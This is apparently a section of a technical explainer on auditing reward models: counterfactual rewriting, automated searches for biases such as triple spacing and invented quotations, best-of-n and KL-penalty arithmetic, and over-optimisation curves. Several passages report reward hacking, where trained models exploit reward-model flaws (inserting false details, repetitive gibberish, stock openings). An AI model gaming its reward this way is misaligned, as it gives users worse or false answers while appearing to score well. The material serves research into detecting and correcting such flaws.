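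Double rewriting assumes that the rewriter's side changes don't depend on the direction of the edit, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's effect. The first assumption fails if, for example, a rewriter adds headings whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one. The estimated effect of length then includes the effect of the headings, however many times the auditor rewrites.

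Some features also don't apply to some responses. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative again, the result was a question about folding them so that they are "annoyingly the same size". The only safeguard they offer is reading a sample of the rewrites. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them about $60, so cost is little obstacle.

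### Comparing the edits with people's choices

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to make pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges.

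List formatting shows why a feature's effect on the score needs to be compared with human preferences. Across the reward models, the version with a list scored higher 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the choices differed on more than half of the pairs. An auditor who measured only the effect on the score might have mistaken the preference for lists for a serious bias and tried to remove it first, although it was the one people shared most.

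The preference data partly explains this. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one response had list formatting, people chose that response 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Exemplars from such data would tend to contain both features. Yet on the edited pairs, where little else differed, the amount of each feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models may have learned to reward features that accompanied good answers in training but that people don't want for their own sake.

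The edited pairs are also useful for repairing reward models. After Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the models on pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was labelled worse, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### How many explanations survive editing

The experiments by He and colleagues give the best available estimate of how often a reader of real examples correctly identifies why one scored higher than another. For a reward model called FsfairX, GPT-4o wrote three explanations for each of 300 response pairs. Both edits worked for only 36% of these explanations.

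Yet the explanations described the responses fairly well. A language model given one explanation and asked to choose the response that fitted it better picked the higher-scoring one 75% of the time. So GPT-4o often identified a real difference between the two responses that didn't cause the gap in score. A rubric that predicts a reward model's choices, like those ARGO searches for, can also describe differences that don't cause those choices.

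He and colleagues then used the edits to train a better explainer, RewardExplainer. They first fine-tuned a small language model on explanations written by GPT-4o. This model wrote several explanations for each of about 4,000 new pairs, and the researchers tested each explanation by editing in both directions. They then trained the model to prefer explanations that had passed both edits over ones that hadn't.

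| Explanations for FsfairX | Adding works | Removing works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o | 46% | 44% | 36% |
| Explainer trained only to imitate GPT-4o | 45% | 42% | 32% |
| Explainer also trained on the results of edits | 65% | 59% | 48% |

Imitation alone did no better than GPT-4o, so the improvement came from the feedback. On two other reward models, the best explainer for each raised the share passing both edits from 35% to 41% and from 38% to 45%. Some of the gain may come from learning to name features that are easy to edit, since training and the final test use the same kind of edit.

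Passing both edits is fairly weak evidence, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If a feature had no effect and each edit moved the score up or down at random, it would pass both about a quarter of the time. He and colleagues also compare each rewrite with the original response instead of rewriting twice. They told the rewriter not to correct mistakes, which should reduce unintended changes, and language models that judged a sample of the edits rated them above 9 out of 10 on average for changing only what was needed. This can't rule out unintended changes, and FsfairX is the same reward model that scored the misspelt film review two points higher after GPT-4o tidied it.

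One of their examples has this problem. Someone asks "Why are waves always on land?", and the proposed explanation is that the reward model favours asking which type of wave the user means. The low-scoring response ended with an irrelevant question about whether there are water waves on the moon. The rewriter replaced this with a question about the type of wave, and the score rose by 2.47 points. Deleting the irrelevant question may have accounted for much of that gain. Removing a similar request from the high-scoring response lowered its score by only 0.31 points, which is probably closer to the request's actual effect.

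Failures are also ambiguous. GPT-4o's explanations did worse than chance both when the rewriter added a feature and when it removed one. A rewriter that improves every text it edits can't explain this, because it would raise the success rate for adding features and lower it for removing them. Perhaps explanations that the rewriter couldn't turn into a small edit counted as failures.

Even so, an auditor who draws ten hypotheses from pairs of real responses should expect six or seven of them to fail. Hypotheses that recur across many pairs may do better, but He and colleagues didn't measure this. It makes sense to test each surviving hypothesis on at least a few dozen new responses and report the average change in score, because that average should be close to zero for a feature that passed by luck.

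### A search that proposes and edits

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes an automated search that both writes hypotheses and edits responses. It looks for features that raise a reward model's score but make a response worse according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stands in for human judges.

The search runs separately for each of 20 topics, such as requests for opinions on political figures. Six open language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores their answers. A language model reads the scored answers to each prompt and proposes features that might explain the scores. Another language model then adds each feature to a batch of answers with as small an edit as possible. For each feature A, the search computes

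R(A) = average of r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which Claude prefers the version with A

A feature counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 50%. The search keeps the features that best combine high R with low J, asks a language model for variations on them, and tests those too. After five rounds, the researchers retested the remaining features with three rewriters from different companies.

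The search on the reward model Skywork-V2-8B produced 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics. Ten of them passed statistical tests on new prompts for both the reward model and Claude.

Using three rewriters was important. One candidate bias was toward long, multi-sentence bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos. With GPT-5 mini as the rewriter, this feature raised the score by 6.37 points, more than any other feature in the final test. With the other two rewriters, it raised the score by 0.27 and 0.99. An auditor using only GPT-5 mini would have reported this as the strongest bias, even though most of the gain probably came from something else that GPT-5 mini changed. Wang and colleagues mostly compared rewrites with originals, so agreement between rewriters was their main protection against unintended changes.

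### Triple spaces and invented quotations

The strangest preference they found was for three spaces between words instead of one. For questions about politics, triple spacing raised the average score by 1.00 to 1.27 points, depending on the rewriter. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 1.2 points implies that people would choose the triple-spaced version 77% of the time, but Claude chose it about 2% of the time.

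None of the original answers had triple spacing, so ranking them could not have revealed this preference. The search found it by accident, after a typo in one answer led the language model to propose spelling errors as a feature. Spelling errors lowered the score by 0.40 points, but the search went on to test variations. Doubled words lowered the score by 0.76, extra spaces raised it by 0.91, and the next round narrowed extra spaces down to triple spaces.

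Wang and colleagues then tested triple spacing on all 20 topics. It raised the average score for 13 of them, by as much as 2.37 points when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory. It lowered the average score for the other seven, including by 2.34 points for explanations of scientific concepts and 3.68 for workplace emails. The average effect across all 20 topics was only +0.07 points, so an auditor who pooled the prompts would have concluded that triple spacing doesn't affect the reward model's scores.

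Nobody has explained the pattern. The reward model may penalise the standard phrases of refusals and disclaimers, and odd spacing may make those phrases harder to detect. This would fit the large gains on conspiracy theories and on questions about whether the chatbot is conscious, which small models often answer with such phrases. But the gain for requests to help with unethical behaviour, which should produce many refusals, was only 0.59. Testing refusals and full answers to the same prompts separately would show whether this explanation is right.

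The effect of ordinary formatting also depends on the prompt. Turning text into a list changed the average score by 0.02 points on a broad mixture of prompts and by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. An auditor should therefore report which prompts were used to measure an effect and be cautious about generalizing a preference found on one topic.

The search's second main finding was that answers to questions about events that never happened scored 1.10 to 1.29 points higher when they included a short, unsourced quotation attributed to a named official or organisation. In one example, the model originally said only that it couldn't provide information about a newspaper's publication history. The edited version added a denial from an invented editor-in-chief called Jane Doe.

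Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was a special case of something broader, so they wrote a new feature by hand to cover any specific, false details that aren't obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, while Claude preferred the edited answers only 16% of the time. A hypothesis can therefore be worded too narrowly even when the effect is real, so a more general version is worth testing before reporting the original. Many of the original answers were short refusals to confirm anything, so the experiment doesn't show that false details would also raise the score of a full and accurate answer.

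### What the search can miss

Wang and colleagues tested whether the search could find known biases by planting them in an ordinary reward model. They added a bonus to the model's score whenever a response began with a filler such as "Sure", contained section headings or contained a list. They subtracted the same amount from the score that stood in for the judge, and added random noise to both scores. Then they checked whether the language model that reads the scored answers proposed the planted feature.

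It could do so even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. This suggests that the language model's proposals depend partly on what is conspicuous in the answers, whether or not it goes with high scores, so the edits are needed to test which proposals are right.

How often the feature occurred mattered more. The language model found it most reliably when only some answers had it, and less reliably when nearly all or nearly none did. Each setting had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. Wang and colleagues conclude that the search probably hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive bias. That seems fair, but the planted features were all easy to see and the test covered only the first step.

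The search relies on its later rounds to find features that are absent from the original answers. In a comparison that gave each version of the search 320 candidates in total, five rounds of variation found stronger biases than proposing all the candidates at once. But the researchers ran each version only once, and triple spacing shows that a single typo can greatly affect the result. Synthetic optima can also supply candidates. If a search for the highest score keeps producing asterisks or exclamations, the auditor can put them into the same editing loop, even if no sampled answer contains them.

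### One reward model, two audits

The studies by Wang and Zhang and their colleagues both used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, so the two approaches can be compared on the same leading reward model. Zhang and colleagues found gibberish that averages up to 43.78 points on this model, against 17.48 for GPT-5's answers. The short name Skywork-V2-8B is ambiguous, because *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists three models of that size: one built on Qwen, one built on Llama 3.1, and a second Llama version with the suffix "40M" that does better on the benchmarks. However, Wang and colleagues give the full name in a footnote. The Llama-based Skywork model for which Christian and colleagues ranked every one-word answer is older, so its top-ranked words can't be added to the comparison.

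An auditor who saw only the gibberish would conclude that the score is badly broken at the extreme, where nonsense beats good answers by an average of 26 points. The auditor might also guess that the model favours repetition, programming terms or malformed text in general, but would have no reason to suspect that it rewards invented quotations or favours lists in how-to guides.

An auditor who saw only the edits would conclude that the model has a handful of moderate biases, most worth one to three points and many limited to certain topics. The problem would look manageable, because small changes to readable answers never come near the region where the gibberish scores so highly. Raw scores can't be compared across prompts, but differences between answers to the same prompt can. Triple spacing raises the score by about a twentieth of the gibberish's average lead over GPT-5.

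Spelling errors and doubled words lowered the score, and triple spacing lowered it on seven topics. These results contradict the idea that a preference for malformed text explains both the triple-spacing and gibberish findings. The doubled words are also weak evidence against a general preference for repetition, because the test used a small batch of political questions and a doubled word is very different from a fragment repeated for hundreds of tokens. In the table's terms, the gibberish has features that ordinary answers lack, and the few relevant edits suggest an artefact.

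Nobody has yet made the edits that would settle the disagreement. One example from the first version of the gibberish search repeats a control marker from the model's vocabulary that never appears in ordinary responses. An auditor could replace every copy of this marker with a common word and score the text again. A large drop in the score would suggest that the marker is responsible, at least in that version. The example from the second version is full of programming terms, so it needs a separate test.

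The auditor could also insert the repeated fragments into GPT-5's answers, starting with one copy and then adding more, and insert random tokens of the same length as a control. If the score falls or stays the same until the fragments make up most of the text, the high scores are a fault confined to text that no user would want. If one or two copies raise the score of a good answer, the fault extends to ordinary responses, and a chatbot could score higher without writing gibberish throughout.

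## Judging whether training would reach the optimum

How much the gibberish matters in practice depends on whether the optimisation method can reach it. A developer who picks the best of 16 ordinary answers will almost never see a text that the language model is extremely unlikely to write, however high it would score. Reinforcement learning can move the model much further from its starting point. For either method, an auditor can roughly estimate whether training would reach the text from how likely the starting model is to write it and how many points it gains.

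### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is to sample n responses to a prompt, score them and keep the highest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of each outcome. Let F(y) be the chance that one sampled response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then

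π_n(y | x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

If no two responses have the same score, F(y) − F⁻(y) is y's starting probability. Raising two numbers between 0 and 1 to the nth power multiplies the gap between them by at most n, so best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before.

Suppose every response with a certain feature outscores every response without it. If 1% of the starting model's responses have the feature, it appears in 15% of best-of-16 selections and in more than 99.99% of best-of-1,000 selections. If one response in a million has it, the figures are 0.0016% and 0.1%. How much higher those responses score makes no difference, because selection uses only the ranking.

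Researchers usually measure how far optimisation has moved a model by the KL divergence, here the average of log(π_new / π_ref) over the new model's responses. The unit is the nat, and one nat is a factor of e, or about 2.7. The standard formula for best-of-n is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound. If a model has only two possible answers, each with a probability of 50%, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when samples almost never repeat, as with long responses, but it can be far too high for one-word answers.

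### What a gain in reward can pay for

For reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, Christian and colleagues write the solution as

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

where π_base is the starting model and β is one divided by the penalty weight, so a larger β means stronger optimisation.

Each point of reward adds β to a text's log-probability, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. A text with starting probability p that scores g points more than ordinary answers therefore becomes about as common as all of them together when

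β = −log p / g

The quantity −log p measures how unlikely the text is, in nats. The toy reward's odd string appeared once in 10²⁰ responses, which is 46 nats, and gained 30 points. It therefore dominates the output once β passes 1.5 (46/30), or equivalently once the penalty weight falls below about 0.65.

The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found was up to 2,048 tokens long and beat GPT-5's answers by an average of 26 points. Suppose it were as unlikely as a string drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Its cost would be

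2,048 × log 128,000 = 2,048 × 11.76 ≈ 24,000 nats

A gain of 26 points offsets this only when β reaches about 926, a penalty weight of about 0.001. The estimate is low for truly random tokens, because a language model puts most of its probability on plausible text.

The high-scoring strings were repetitive, though, and repeated text adds far fewer nats, because once a fragment has appeared several times, a language model usually assigns a high probability to the next copy. If the first 50 tokens add 11.76 nats each and the model gives each of the other 1,998 a probability of 99%, the total is 588 + 20 = 608 nats, and β has to reach only 23. At 90% per token, the total is about 800 nats and the required β is 31.

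| Text | Cost in nats | Gain in points | β needed | Samples needed for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening phrase found in 1% of answers | 4.6 | 2 | 2.3 | 100 |
| Toy reward's odd string | 46 | 30 | 1.5 | 10²⁰ |
| 2,048 tokens, mostly repetition | 608 | 26 | 23 | 10²⁶⁴ |
| 2,048 tokens, as unlikely as random ones | 24,000 | 26 | 926 | more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

Training tends to find ordinary biases first because the starting model already produces them, even though they add little reward. The opening phrase and its two-point gain are a hypothetical example of this.

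The printed examples of the gibberish mix repeated fragments with other tokens, so the true number of nats probably lies between the last two rows. An auditor can measure it by running the string through the starting model once and summing −log of each token's probability. That sum is for one exact string, but many strings may score about as well. If a million equally unlikely strings do, the total for producing one of them, no matter which, is 14 nats lower. If almost any 50 tokens would work as the opening, most of the 588 nats drop out of the total.

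Whether a penalty protects enough in general depends on how quickly scoring errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a penalty can work when the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare. With heavy-tailed errors, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. For example, if errors larger than t occur with probability 1/t², an error of 1,000 points requires 13.8 nats of divergence from the starting model, and an error of a million points requires only twice that. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails.

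### Getting there one step at a time

The formula describes where training with a penalty would end if it ran to completion. Without a penalty, β is infinite, and the end point is the highest-scoring text. But a model learns only from responses it actually writes, so training can reach that text only if those responses lead toward it.

Training can move a model far from its starting point because each update builds on the last. Suppose a developer repeatedly picks the best of 16 responses and retrains the model to imitate the selections. One round can make a response up to 16 times as likely, two rounds 256 times, and 220 rounds could raise its log-probability by 608 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports that, without a KL penalty, divergence from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. With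 best-of-n sampling, it grows only with the logarithm of n.

The reward must also rise as the model moves towards the optimum. If half-garbled answers score badly, updates will push the model back towards ordinary prose before it reaches the high-scoring gibberish. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by garbling the language model's output from the start. About 1% of the garbled responses outscored GPT-5's answers before any training.

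A more typical training run on the same reward model did not end in gibberish. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps with GRPO, a method that makes responses more likely if they score above the average for their prompt. The trained model's answers averaged 204 tokens, and its accuracy on trivia questions stayed at its starting level. The penalty weight was 0.02, or β = 50, at which a gain of 26 points offsets the penalty for 1,300 nats. By that calculation, the reward gain from the repetitive text in the table would have outweighed its penalty, so perhaps training found no path to it. Alternatively, the effective β may have been lower, because GRPO normally divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses. With a spread of five points, the effective β would be about 10, and the same gain would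 offset the penalty for only 260 nats.

### The over-optimisation curves

Training can go wrong long before it produces anything bizarre. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

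best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. The whole gain would be gone at 25 nats, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method may be harmful for the other. In their setup, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

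Simple random noise in the smaller models can't explain why the gold score fell. Selecting on a noisy score partly selects for noise, but true quality still rises if the noise is independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" no longer holds. The gold model was also a reward model, so the experiment doesn't measure errors the gold model shared with the smaller ones.

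The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found this using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

More preference data allows further optimisation, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove for a simplified setting that the possible improvement grows roughly with

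√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data supports only about twice the divergence. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best gold score followed √log M closely. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but √M fitted much worse.

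The theory treats each response's quality as independent of the others', but real reward models generalise between similar responses, so log M is only a rough guide to how much divergence is safe. Even so, a text that takes hundreds of nats of divergence to reach is far beyond what 300,000 comparisons could support.

### What trained models exploit

Training is most likely to exploit biases that favour behaviour the starting model already shows. *One Bias After Another* found several such biases in five reward models, four of them among the strongest available. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise got right, the model favoured the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. A chatbot can sound confident or agree with a user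 without producing unusual text, so even weak optimisation can make both more common.

Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues repeated their GRPO training with a penalty of 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. At the higher penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41 on trivia questions and didn't change on multiple-choice questions. The model probably cut hedges because they take up words and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. A lighter penalty might do less harm, since 8 points per 100 tokens is heavy compared with the one to three points that most of the biases Wang and colleagues measured on this reward model were worth.

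The same study proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the set, because the result of training also depends on the starting model. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

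They also retested a published correction for length bias. It seemed to work when they pooled all prompts, where the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, all four leading reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three had a stronger length bias than before the correction. Best-of-n compares responses to the same prompt, so this within-prompt bias, which the pooled figure did not show, would affect selection.

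Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, watched such patterns spread during training. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write replies for a counselling service and, separately, short stories. In both runs the reward kept rising, while scores on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of the short-story run, nearly every story contained "galactic", whatever the prompt.

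In their remedy, a language model reads a sample of responses every five training steps and writes penalties for patterns that the reward seems to encourage. A second model checks every response for those patterns and subtracts points. This raised the final counselling benchmark score from 3.37 to 3.80 and the story score from 54.8 to 60.5.

Baldo and colleagues also used the patterns to make about 15,000 new comparisons and retrained the counselling reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a language model trained against it still over-optimised, mostly through new patterns. An auditor can therefore learn little from the original reward model about how the retrained one will fail, and has to test the retrained one separately.

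### Reading the outputs of a moderately optimised model

These outputs are a third kind of evidence, between exemplars and unconstrained optima. Like exemplars, they are text a language model really writes, but optimisation has already pushed them towards higher scores. They can also reveal problems that no single response shows. For example, an auditor reading top-scoring examples would have little reason to object to a reply that opens with "Okay", which is harmless unless most replies open that way.

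The auditor can get outputs at several strengths without training anything. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and scored them all once. From such a pool of N responses, the chance that the response ranked k from the bottom wins a random draw of n is

C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The auditor can use these chances to pick examples for n = 1, 16, 256 and so on, or to calculate how common a feature is at each n. To imitate training with a KL penalty, the auditor can instead give response i the weight

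w_i = exp(β r_i) / Σ_j exp(β r_j)

and raise β in steps. Reweighting 8,192 responses can't represent a divergence above log 8,192, or 9 nats, and it becomes unreliable sooner, once one or two responses hold most of the weight.

To study stronger optimisation, an auditor needs real training runs with outputs saved at regular intervals. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing corrections with at least two starting models from different families and tracking length, confidence and agreement with users. The auditor should also have human judges, or another judge that doesn't share the reward model's training, measure quality to find where quality stops improving.

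Best-of-n doesn't change the language model, so apart from chance, a feature becomes more common only if it tends to accompany higher scores. Reinforcement learning can also spread habits that the reward doesn't favour, as with the bent tennis rackets that Hong and colleagues found in retrained image generators. The story reward may favour science fiction, or training may have settled on one of many themes that would have scored equally well. If "galactic" also becomes more common in best-of-n stories as n rises, the first explanation is more likely. Scoring stories before and after changing their setting, with the plot and style kept the same, would test this explanation directly.

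### When nobody optimises the score

Many classifiers only label the inputs they receive, and nobody trains a generator against them. For these, the auditor should ask which inputs the classifier will receive in use. A camera that counts garden birds will photograph many feeders, so the link between feeders and hummingbirds could ruin its counts, but it will never photograph the static that a search without a prior produces. The useful test is the error rate on photographs from that kind of camera, including photographs of feeders with no birds.

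The answer changes if someone gains by fooling the classifier. The sender of a banned image can alter its pixels before uploading it, and only has to push its score past a threshold, not find the highest-scoring image. The auditor should work out what an attacker can change, how many attempts the system allows, and whether it returns scores or only decisions. Keeping the weights secret is not enough protection, because Zhang and colleagues found their gibberish using only scores.

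A classifier's role can also change. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor was first used to filter images and later became a training target. Even filtering is a mild form of optimisation. Keeping the top 1% of a collection makes each remaining image's share of it 100 times as large. That is a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the original collection, more than best-of-16 sampling produces.
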